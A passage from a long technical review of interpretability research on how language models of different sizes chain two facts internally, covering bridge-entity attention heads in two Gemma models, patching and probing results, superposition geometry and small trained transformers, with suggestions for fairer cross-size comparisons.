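A patch can transfer a country only if the model has identified it. Suppose the country reaches the final comma on 95% of prompts in the larger model and 60% in the smaller one (both numbers are invented). Even if the heads in both models worked equally well whenever the country was present, the average effect in the smaller model would be only 63% as large. The country can be present even when the model answers wrongly. For example, a model might have learned that EPFL is in Switzerland but not that Switzerland's code is 41, and a patch from that prompt could still transfer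 Switzerland.

The scoring probably favours the smaller model, because a less accurate model will probably have a smaller D_norm, the normal answer's lead before patching. The same change in logits then gives a higher logit-difference variation. If a patch reduces the lead by 2, for example, the variation is 0.25 when D_norm is 8 and 0.67 when it is 3. The smaller Gemma still scored lower, which makes the difference harder to dismiss, but a small D_norm makes the exact ranking of that model's heads less reliable.

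Replacing one pair of heads is also a bigger change in the smaller model. A pair is a quarter of the heads in a layer and about 1% of all heads in the smaller model, compared with a sixteenth and 0.14% in the larger one. This should again make strong effects easier to get in the smaller model.

However, the search for the best pair favours the larger model, which has 736 pairs to choose from, while the smaller model has 104. If every score were random noise from the same bell curve, the best of 736 would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 104 about 2.5. This advantage is too small to explain the effects in the larger Gemma, which appeared in many different transfers, but it slightly exaggerates the difference between the models.

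The noisier separation is harder to interpret than the weaker patching effect. With fewer heads, each one may serve more functions, and cosine similarity can easily miss a country's representation when it makes up only a small part of a head's output.

Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, which may matter more in some models than in others. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that changing an activation's direction was 23 times as harmful as changing its length by an equivalent amount in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and 57 times as harmful in one with 1.4 billion. If smaller Gemma models also keep relatively more of their information in the length, cosine similarity would miss more in them than in larger ones. The paper warns against reading much into two sizes from one family, and the pattern is different in other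 families.

The comparison of the two Gemmas has the same weakness, because it covers only two sizes and, for the smaller one, a single transfer out of twelve. Testing a different transfer might have revealed different heads. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for the most important connections between components on variants of the same task in the same model. On average, the sets for two variants shared only 30% to 66% of their combined connections.

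In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to keep track of which items belong together. The connections found on one variant of the task reproduced only 39% of the model's performance on a second variant, while the connections found on the second variant itself reproduced 93%. Nobody knows yet whether the smaller Gemma's bridge heads would work across many transfers, as the larger model's do.

### Clean structure in a tiny transformer

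Hong and colleagues also found very clean structure in models thousands of times smaller than either Gemma. One of these, the transformer mentioned earlier that infers what number to add, has two layers with one attention head each and a 128-dimensional residual stream, which implies roughly 400,000 parameters.

For each added number, the researchers averaged the output of the second attention layer over 200 prompts. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to these averages. When they trained the model on 4, 8 or 16 added numbers, spaced three apart, it learned the task almost perfectly. The averages lay on a line in numerical order, and the direction of that line accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation.

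The structure changed with 32 added numbers spaced one apart. Accuracy reached only about 90%, and the averages formed a small helix, with odd and even numbers on separate arcs. The best two directions accounted for 84.5% of the variation and the best three for 96.1%.

The number of tasks, their spacing and the training batch size all changed along with the accuracy, so we can't tell whether the structure is simpler because the model has mastered the task. A helix also isn't necessarily a worse representation than a line. Hong and colleagues point out that other researchers have found language models representing numbers on a helix when they add. Training the 32-number model to 100% accuracy would be a good test, because incomplete mastery can explain the helix only if the helix then straightens into a line.

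Tiny transformers also produced orderly structures when the hidden quantity was continuous. In one task, the model had to continue a path around a circle of unknown radius. The averages for different radii lay along a smooth curve, and two directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation. For paths around rectangles, which have two unknown side lengths, two directions accounted for 92%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the results for Gemma. They come from averages over many prompts, which remove most of the noise, while the similarities for Gemma compare individual prompts. The tiny models also have no facts to recall and only one kind of task to do. Still, individual activations clustered clearly in a test with two added numbers, so the clean structure doesn't come only from averaging. A small model can evidently represent a hidden concept cleanly, at least when it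 has only a simple task to do.

### Does separation follow accuracy?

The larger Gemma provides better evidence that separation depends on how well a model does the task. Although the model's size stayed the same, accuracy, separation and the influence of the bridge heads all rose with the number of examples, and all three were lower for the company puzzles.

So the smaller Gemma with 20 examples may resemble the larger one with too few examples to infer the pattern. To check, one could reduce the number of examples for the larger model until it also solves about 72% of the city-to-capital puzzles, then compare the two models' heads. If the larger model's heads were still much stronger, low accuracy alone couldn't explain the difference.

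Hong and colleagues think the weak bridge heads probably explain the smaller model's low accuracy. The heads could also be weak because the model hasn't inferred "capital" from the examples, in which case identifying the country would do little to help it answer. Doubling the output of the smaller model's bridge heads would help distinguish these possibilities. Kim and colleagues corrected many wrong answers this way in much larger models. If doubling also corrected the smaller model's answers, a weak bridge signal would be at least part of the problem.

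Comparisons across many models show the same link between structure and accuracy, but they don't separate it from the effect of size. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models inferred concepts from 24 examples. The more closely a model's arrangement of concepts resembled that of LLaMA 3 70B, the more often it named the right concept, with a correlation of 0.976. Larger models trained on more text also tended to resemble LLaMA 3 70B more, so either accuracy or size could explain the resemblance.

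Qwen2-0.5B is an exception that suggests size matters. It ranked fairly high on a measure that combines model size with the amount of training text, presumably because it had trained on a lot of text, but its concepts were arranged quite differently from those of LLaMA 3 70B. The paper suggests that the model may have been too small or its training data too poor.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) offers cleaner evidence for an effect of size, because it uses Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The larger models separated information about two- and three-word sequences more clearly, and the correlation with size was statistically significant. But larger Pythia models are also generally better at predicting text, so ability could still explain the result. Separating word sequences is also very different from separating concepts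 such as "Canada" and "capital".

### LLaMA 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters

In an early comparison from February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tried to measure the two hops separately in LLaMA 2. They used 45,595 questions of 52 types. Each question states the relations, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

To test for the first hop, they changed a question so that it described Stevie Wonder instead of someone else. They then used the logit lens to check whether the first token of his name scored higher at the end of the description. They made the change in two ways:

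- Entity substitution changes the song, for example from "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'".
- Relation substitution changes the relation, for example from "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'".

To test for the second hop, they slightly altered the activation in the direction that most raises the score of Stevie Wonder's name. They checked whether this made the model's predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". These are the shares of questions that passed each test, at the best layer for each model:

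| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hop, entity substitution | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation substitution | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop became more reliable as model size increased, but the second did not. The number of question types with strong evidence for the second hop, meaning a pass rate above 80%, fell from ten to seven to five with increasing size. The pass rate expected by chance is 50% for each hop.

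With relation substitution, the share for both hops together rose from 38% in the smallest model to 43% in the largest, where chance is 25%. The first hop could account for all of this increase. If the two tests were independent, the relation-substitution figures in the table would give a rise from 40% to 46%. With entity substitution, the share for both hops did not rise.

These tests count any improvement, however small, so they can't show whether the bridge has a stronger effect in the larger models. The result for the second hop also depends on how the researchers altered the activation. Raising the score of the word "Stevie" may not strengthen the concept that later layers use, and Zahedi and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 3 show how different the two effects can be. The flat result is therefore fairly weak evidence that larger LLaMA models are no better at using the bridge.

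A patch produces the type-corrected answer only if the heads deliver the new country and the later layers then use it to find the capital. The smaller Gemma's low score could come from a failure at either step. A linear probe for the country, trained at the final comma and tested on unfamiliar cities, would show whether the country is less available at that position in the smaller model or just less useful to its later layers.

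### The same algorithm at different sizes

The basic algorithm seems to change little with size on tasks that even small models can do. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* covers Pythia models on four simple tasks, including the sentences about John and Mary. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that could reproduce at least 80% of a model's performance.

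In the John and Mary task, some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to steer later heads away from "John", and the later heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Tigges and colleagues worked out this algorithm in a model with 160 million parameters, then measured how much each step contributed in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. The smallest model's circuit lacked one kind of head that detects repeated names, but the overall algorithm was the same.

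The largest of these models has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, a larger ratio than between the two Gemmas, so a size difference this large doesn't necessarily lead to a different mechanism. This comparison is also much better controlled, because the models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens and perform about equally well on the tasks.

Specialized heads also appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Those that copy the right name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Even the smaller Gemma trained on hundreds of times more text, so it should have had enough training to develop common kinds of head. Rarer kinds might still need more text, as the simplified model of Catteau and colleagues suggests.

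Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between r = 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, though there were so few models that the weaker correlations could be chance. This is in some tension with the idea that larger models concentrate a task in fewer, more specialized heads, but it doesn't refute it, because a larger circuit can still be a smaller share of a larger model.

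Individual heads also changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 5 that helped continue sequences, such as from "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that function late in training, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it. Comparing specific heads at the end of training can therefore make two models look more different than they are.

Tigges and colleagues warn that the similarity may not extend to tasks that small models can't do, because harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The geography puzzles could be one such task. The smaller Gemma has something like the larger model's bridge heads, which suggests a weaker version of the same mechanism, but it fails so many puzzles that it may often be doing something else.

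Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, asked whether the important components of a small model can predict those of a larger one. They learned a mapping from the small model's attention heads and MLP blocks to the large model's. To score a prediction, they kept the predicted components as they were, replaced the activations of the rest with those from an altered prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. These are the results for multiple-choice questions:

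| Models, in billions of parameters | Score of predicted components | Score of components found directly | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 1 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% |
| Llama 3, 1 to 8 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Llama 3, 3 to 8 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 3 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 to 3 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% |

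An untrained, random mapping scored 0.25 in most cases. The Llama results for this task don't clearly support Shao and colleagues' conclusion that transfer gets harder as the size difference grows. The predicted components scored about the same each time, but the share recovered fell because the direct search worked much better on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the 3-billion-parameter one. In Qwen, the predictions were only a little better than chance, even between models of similar size.

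These results show that a comparison can depend heavily on the search method. Shao and colleagues note that such searches often become less reliable as models get deeper and wider. The larger Gemma's bridge heads still stood out, even though this problem may have made them harder to find.

The strongest pairs of bridge heads in the two Gemmas are both just past the middle of the network, in layer 15 of 26 and layer 24 of 46. Their similar depth is little reason to think they do the same job, because when Shao and colleagues matched components by relative depth alone, the predictions were no better than chance on any of their six tasks.

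### What a fair comparison would require

The simplest improvement would be to test both Gemma models on the same prompts and keep only those where both get the single hops and the combined question right. This would remove most of the effect of missing facts and misread patterns, but it would leave mainly easy items. The researchers should therefore separately report the prompts where both models know the single hops but only the larger one can combine them, since any advantage in combining facts should be most visible there.

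Before comparing similarities between activations across models, researchers should subtract each model's average activation, using the same balanced set of countries, sources and kinds of answer. Comparing layers at similar relative depths would also help. *Capsule Lens* reports that concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B generally become more entangled toward the later layers, so separation might be worse at the smaller Gemma's second pair of heads, which is about 85% of the way through the network. Relative depth can't identify matching heads, but it can prevent comparing a middle layer with a late one.

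The search for heads should cover all twelve transfers in both models. Researchers could choose the heads using half of the transfers and test them on the other half, so that the larger model gains no advantage from having more pairs to choose from. They could then patch the same share of heads in each model, such as 1%, which is one pair in the smaller Gemma and about seven in the larger one. Plotting the effect as they add more heads would show whether the smaller model has a weaker bridge or spreads it across more of its heads.

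Counting the important components two models share is less informative, because the result depends on the size of the circuits. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that common measures of overlap respond differently when one circuit is larger. Suppose that, once components are matched between the models, a circuit of 10 lies entirely inside a circuit of 40. The overlap is 100% as a share of the smaller circuit, but only 25% as a share of the combined set.

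A fair comparison should also report the rank of the type-corrected answer and check the other possible answers. Similarity scores can't replace these measurements. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports side effects, so a larger model could have tidier clusters without allowing more precise control over the country.

Most importantly, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same text with the same method, ideally with more than one training run at each size. The Pythia models come closest, but they were trained on only 300 billion tokens and may be too weak for the puzzles. Even the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* struggled with a different kind of two-hop question, so a suitable family of models could be expensive to train.

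An easier step would be to add the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Google distilled both this model and the 2-billion-parameter one and gave their heads the same size, but trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. If its bridge heads were nearly as strong as those of the 27-billion-parameter model, neither distillation nor head size could explain why the 2-billion-parameter model's bridge heads are so weak.

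## Why might size help?

Extra layers, longer vectors, more parameters and more training text could each help a larger model get from Oshawa to Canada to Ottawa. Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained to study this. Adding layers or parameters helped those models until they had enough for the task, but did little after that. Changes in training often determined whether they succeeded or failed.

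### Depth: finding the bridge too late

A model that identifies Canada late may already have passed the layers where it could look up the capital. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues tested this idea in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped questions that a model could still answer without the song or the first relation. Among the wrong answers, they studied only those where the model could answer both hops separately.

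Using a patchscope, they found that Lennon usually became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and Ono at the end of the prompt in later ones. They then tried what they call back-patching, in which they took the activation at one position in a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the model from there. The model in effect runs some of its layers twice. If it first identified Lennon only after the early layers that may store the fact about his wife, it can use those layers on the second run.

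| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | Layer 7.7 | Layer 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | Layer 27.1 | Layer 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Layer 5.4 | Layer 4.9 | 56% |
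| Pythia 12B | 36 | Layer 5.0 | Layer 6.3 | 62% |

The layer numbers are averages, and the last column is for patches at the end of the prompt. Patches at the end of the first hop's description corrected between 32% and 66%.

The evidence that wrong answers come from late bridges is mixed. The bridge appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, but only in Llama 3 8B was the difference more than about two layers. In that model, information that affected the output also began to leave the description earlier for wrong answers (layer 7.5 on average, against 10.2 for right ones), perhaps before the bridge was ready. However, Biran and colleagues used a looser test for wrong answers. Any change in the output counted, whereas for right answers the change had to make the answer wrong. The looser test alone could make the effect appear in earlier layers.

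The back-patching percentages are also generous, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of questions would count as corrected. The chances aren't independent, and the successful pairs in LLaMA 2 13B were concentrated in certain layers, which luck wouldn't explain. Still, inserting unrelated activations at the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. As Biran and colleagues acknowledge, back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

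Back-patching corrected more of the failures of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than of the 8-billion-parameter one. If small models fail because they run out of layers, it should help the deepest model least. The result therefore doesn't support depth as the reason larger models do better. It doesn't rule depth out either, because the larger model has 3,160 pairs of layers to try and the questions it still gets wrong are probably different.

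The order of the hops is also less certain than it seemed in 2024. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports cases where the answer becomes readable before the bridge, but the Gemma 3 experiments showed that this order can be misleading.

### How many layers and examples does each hop need?

*Hopping Too Late* can't vary the number of layers while keeping everything else the same. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* does this with small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on facts about invented people, such as who is whose instructor. The models saw every fact separately, along with a sample of multi-hop questions, and then had to answer new questions. These are the percentages they got right:

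| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Each extra hop needs roughly one more layer, as with the sequential query described earlier. But two hops need only three layers, and the smaller Gemma has 26, so the number of layers alone is unlikely to limit its performance on the Oshawa puzzle.

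The paper also proves that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops in the worst case. In a question like "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name. The positions that hold the relations can't see the name, so they have to pass on enough information to give the right answer for any name. With L layers, H heads per layer and vectors of d numbers at p bits each, the heads can pass at most 4LHpd bits to the last four positions. For a suitable set of relations, describing the combined effect of k hops takes at least k/2 bits. This gives

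> L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof assumes that the name doesn't affect where the heads attend. The bound is also extremely loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768-number vectors, 12 heads per layer and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't rule out a one-layer model for any chain in these experiments. The accuracy table is much better evidence of how many layers a short chain needs.

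Longer chains also need far more training questions. These are the smallest numbers that gave at least 80% accuracy:

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

The researchers didn't test a smaller number of training questions for two hops, so fewer might be enough. The number needed seems to depend mainly on how many ways the relations can be combined. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop combinations. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, a model learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions.

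GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which are deeper and wider than the smallest GPT-2, needed just as many questions to learn three and four hops on the smaller dataset. Changing the order of training helped much more. A model that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only modestly. All these models are tiny by current standards, with at most about 770 million parameters, but this is one of the few comparisons in which size and data vary separately, and data clearly matters more.

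### Width: room for more concepts

A vector of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A language model needs to represent far more concepts than that, so their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. When "Canada" is active, a component that checks for "Japan" will pick up a little of the signal. A wider model has a larger d, so it could have less of this interference.

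The size of the overlap is easy to estimate for random directions. Take two vectors of length 1 and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction each has the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/d and a typical overlap is

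> 1 / √d

The smaller Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 numbers, which gives a typical overlap of 0.021. The larger Gemma's has 4,608, which gives 0.015. Doubling the width reduces the typical overlap by only 29%. If "Canada" and "capital" were the only active concepts, neither amount of overlap would cause difficulty.

A real activation may contain hundreds of concepts, whose small overlaps add up. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts are active, each as strongly as "Canada" would be. Their combined interference would typically be about √(100/d), or 0.21 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. If a component treats any signal above 0.5 as "Japan", interference would trigger it about 8 times in 1,000 in the smaller model and 3 times in 10,000 in the larger. The 100 concepts and the 0.5 threshold are invented, but the calculation illustrates how a modest reduction in overlap could prevent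 most of these errors.

A model can arrange its concept directions to overlap less than random ones would, but only up to a point. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a mathematical result that when there are far more than d directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 1/√d. Some concepts can still overlap less than others. In a small network that they trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs, more frequent features overlapped less. If language models do the same, even a small one may represent familiar countries with little overlap, and extra width would mostly help with rarer intermediate concepts.

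Liu and colleagues also looked at four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the overlaps between the vectors that the output layer uses to score tokens. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, as the geometry predicts. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell almost as fast, in proportion to 1/d^0.91.

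This supports the idea that width reduces interference, but it doesn't show that width produces cleaner bridges. The measured vectors represent words at the output, whereas the bridge appears in the middle of the network. The wider models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues treat processing across layers as a separate source of error, so depth could account for much of the fall in total error.

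The Gemma results also don't fit a simple explanation based on width. Whatever the model's width, each head's output has at most 256 independent dimensions in the smaller model and 128 in the larger. Random directions within one head's output would therefore overlap more in the larger model (0.088 against 0.063), yet its strongest heads separate countries more cleanly. The advantage may instead come from having more heads, which could allow more specialization, as suggested earlier.

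### Stored knowledge: learning each fact twice

A transformer may need two copies of a fact because it can't return to its earlier layers. It would need facts about bosses in its later layers to answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", and in its earlier layers to answer "Who is Bob's boss's mother?" A larger model has more room for this duplication.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for signs of this duplication by measuring how much models can learn. Earlier research had found that transformers can memorize about 2 bits of information per parameter. If two-hop questions require two copies of each fact, a model should be able to memorize only half as many facts.

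Their models learned about invented people, each with 17 randomly chosen relations to other people and four other properties, such as a birth city. With 1,000 people, naming one takes about 10 bits. If we ignore the names themselves and the other properties, the possible methods have very different costs:

| Method | Information to store | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store each fact once and reuse it | 170,000 bits | 85,000 |
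| Store each fact twice | 340,000 bits | 170,000 |
| Memorize every two-hop answer | 2.9 million bits | 1.4 million |

The measurements were more consistent with the models storing each fact twice than with either alternative. When the models could write out the intermediate person, they learned more than they could have if they stored each fact twice, and came close to the limit for storing each fact once. This makes sense because a written name re-enters the model at the first layer.

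The models' mistakes were consistent with this. They could answer a new question when each of its two facts had appeared as the same hop in other questions. They couldn't use a fact as a second hop if it had never been one in training, even though they had learned it as a single fact and might have used it as a first hop.

Two results weaken the case. The models stored single facts at about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of the expected 2, so that benchmark for capacity is uncertain. Linear probes also found the bridge no more easily in models that had apparently learned to combine facts than in models that had memorized the answers. The probes may have missed it, but they provide no direct evidence of two separate lookups. The models had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters, so the result might not apply to language models thousands of times larger.

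Small models can also get stuck on an inefficient method. In another experiment, Johnston and colleagues gave each person only four relations and used ten two-hop questions for every single-hop one. Memorizing a two-hop answer reduced the total error 2.5 times as much as learning a single fact. The models filled up with memorized answers and never learned to combine facts, although they had enough capacity to do much better by combining them. The researchers suspect that a model would have to lose some memorized answers before it could switch methods. A larger model would have spare room for the better method, so size might help a model find a solution that would also have fit in a smaller one.

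For the Oshawa puzzle, a second copy of the capitals would use very little of a model's capacity. Picking each of 40 capitals from a list of 100,000 places takes fewer than 700 bits, while a model with 2 billion parameters could hold about 4 billion bits. The smaller Gemma surely has room for the capitals in its later layers, though its training may not have put them there. Duplicating obscure facts could take up much more capacity, because there are so many of them.

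### Do extra parameters help or hurt?

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, asked how small a model can be and still infer new facts as well as any larger one. They trained models on networks of facts with some links missing. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, the model should infer that A is C's grandfather without having seen that fact. The model had to choose the right person from ten options.

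One of the networks was built from real data, with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts from the Freebase database. Larger models fitted the training facts better, but after long training, their error on the missing facts fell with size and then rose. The largest models were memorizing the training facts at the expense of the general rules.

Wang and colleagues found that the extra parameters did no harm if training stopped at the right time. At their best points in training, larger models could match the smallest sufficient one. Long training in this study repeated the same facts many times. At 1,024 facts per step, each Freebase fact appeared about 33 times in 10,000 steps. Developers of large language models usually repeat their text much less, so the harm seen after long training is a poor reason to expect a 27-billion-parameter model to infer facts less well than a smaller one.

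The smallest sufficient size grew with the complexity of the network of facts. The researchers measured complexity by how unpredictable a random walk along the links can be:

> complexity = number of entities × (log λ + relation uncertainty)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of which entities are linked. λ is larger when a walk has more possible next steps. The relation uncertainty measures how hard it is to predict the type of the next link. Each additional bit of complexity required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The straight-line fit was good (R² = 0.85) and also predicted the best model size for the Freebase network.

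This is about 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter for memorized facts. Inferring facts is probably harder than storing them, but the two figures measure information so differently that their ratio means little. Wang and colleagues also replaced all names with random numbers in the main experiments. Real names contain clues that could let a smaller model perform the same task.

Together with the results on duplicated facts, this suggests that size helps up to a threshold that depends on what the model has to learn. A model the size of the smaller Gemma could be above the threshold for countries and capitals but below it for the birth years of film directors.

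### Training: when knowing both hops isn't enough

Suppose a model learns that Oshawa is in Canada and that Canada's capital is Ottawa. In the first fact, "Canada" is an output, so the model only needs an activation that makes the word likely to come next. In the second, "Canada" is an input, with its own vector at the first layer. The model can learn both facts without treating the output and the input as the same thing.

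Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show that this gap can make two-hop questions impossible for small models. They trained GPT-2-style models on single hops between invented items. When they used the activation that should represent the bridge after the first hop as the input to the second hop, the models never found the answer.

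They then added training examples, called identity bridges, in which each bridge leads to itself, like "Canada → Canada". The models had still seen no two-hop questions in training, but they now answered nearly all of them correctly on the simplest version of the task. When the researchers kept these examples for only some of the bridges, accuracy closely followed the share they had kept. This is strong evidence that the examples caused the improvement.

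A stripped-down model shows why they help. It adds up the scores that each word in the question gives to each possible answer. With invented scores, a question about Oshawa could look like this:

| Part of the question | Canada | Japan | Ottawa | Tokyo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oshawa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The country of | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The capital of | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

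Ottawa wins because the word "Oshawa" adds a point to its score, although no training example links the two. The point comes from the scores learned for the word "Canada". That word has to add a point to Canada because of the identity bridge, and a point to Ottawa because of the fact about Canada's capital. "Oshawa" also has to add a point to Canada. Lin and colleagues prove that training is biased towards solutions in which words share patterns of scores, so "Oshawa" acquires the whole pattern, including the point for Ottawa. Without the identity bridge, "Canada" doesn't have to add a point to itself, and the two words have no pattern in common. "Oshawa" then adds no point to Ottawa, which ties with Tokyo.

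The model never goes from Oshawa to Canada and then to Ottawa. It has learned a direct link between the two cities, although it needed a better connection to the bridge, Canada. Full GPT-2-style models had similar patterns of scores. Their accuracy also fell as the researchers gave each source more relations leading to different answers, as one would expect if the source is linked directly to several answers. Starting training with smaller weights, or penalizing large weights more, made the activation after the first hop more like the bridge's own activation. Either change also restored much of the lost accuracy without making the models larger.

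It is less clear that large language models work this way. Lin and colleagues trained several of them further on single facts, then left the first relation out of the question, as in "the novel was born in the city of". The right city became more likely, which they take as evidence of a direct link. But the prompt could easily lead a model to the novel's author, so the model might still go through the bridge. Ordinary pretraining also seems to teach models to repeat a word on request, which is a form of identity bridge. Even a small pretrained model can surely repeat "Canada", so a missing identity bridge probably isn't what limits the smaller Gemma.

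Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, identify a problem that repeating words wouldn't solve. They trained an eight-layer model on a large set of single facts, but used only some of those facts in two-hop training questions. They then tested new questions:

| First hop used in two-hop training | Second hop used in two-hop training | Result on new questions |
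| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| No | Yes | Partial success, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The model could recall each of these facts separately. The result depended on whether the second fact had already been used as a second hop, as in the EleutherAI experiments.

The model had usually computed the bridge by the fifth layer. To test whether it represented the bridge consistently, the researchers replaced the bridge's activation with one for the same bridge from a different fact. Early in training, this swap made the model answer incorrectly. Later it did not, and at about the same time the model became able to answer new questions. Representing the bridge consistently therefore seems to be part of how the model answers them.

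But a consistent bridge isn't enough if the upper layers can't use it. When the model processes "Canada, capital" as a single fact, its lower layers can retrieve Ottawa, so the upper layers only have to turn that activation into a word and never learn to find Ottawa from Canada. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the final activation from the fifth layer's activation almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

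Their interventions are more convincing. They further trained only the upper layers, on single facts given as internal activations instead of words. This training included no new two-hop examples, but it in effect gave the upper layers a usable copy of the facts and substantially improved results on the questions the model had failed.

The other remedy needs no second copy. The researchers made the top four layers identical to the bottom four, so the model runs the same layers twice. It then generalized to all four kinds of question. This looped model is as deep as the original but has only half as many distinct layers, so it did better with fewer parameters. Subramani suspects that the same basic design lies behind GPT-6 Astra's longer chains. Back-patching imitates this design in a model that wasn't trained with it.

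These experiments suggest one way extra training text could help a larger model, regardless of its capacity. The larger Gemma's later layers may have been trained more on mapping a country to its capital.

### Do cleaner concepts lead to better answers?

Representing "Canada" and "capital" more cleanly may not make a model answer more accurately. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues examined a similar question in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025) and found that a model can extract the right concept and still not use it well.

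In one of their tasks, a small transformer sees pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown formula and has to predict the output for a new input:

> y = z · x

The weights z are shared by all the examples in a prompt, like the rule "give the capital" in the Oshawa puzzle. A standard transformer can compare the new input directly with the examples without working out z, so the researchers built a version with a bottleneck. One part of the network compresses the examples into a short vector, and another part must predict from only that vector and the new input.

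The bottleneck worked as intended. On most tasks with a known z, a linear probe could read z from the short vector. Changing the vector could also produce the prediction that the new z implied, which wasn't possible with the standard transformer. By these tests, the bottleneck model represented the task much more cleanly.

The bottleneck model's predictions were no better than the standard model's. On familiar kinds of input, both were very accurate, with the standard model slightly ahead, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers then tried harder tests. For formulas, they used inputs spread over a range three times as wide as in training. For other tasks, including visual puzzles and predicting the effects of switching off genes, they used new combinations of familiar parts. The bottleneck still gave no significant advantage. Training it explicitly to represent z didn't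 help either, apart from a small gain on the visual puzzles.

Replacing the second part of the network with the correct formula let the model solve most of the tasks, even on unfamiliar inputs, using the z it had extracted. For these tasks, the weak point was therefore the part that used the concept, not the part that found it. The model still could not solve a task where z was the full set of weights of another neural network, which is very hard to infer from examples.

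Larger bottleneck models also had a more readable z, but the standard transformer extrapolated the linear formula better at every size. Someone comparing probe scores across sizes could easily have concluded that the larger models predicted better because their representations were cleaner.

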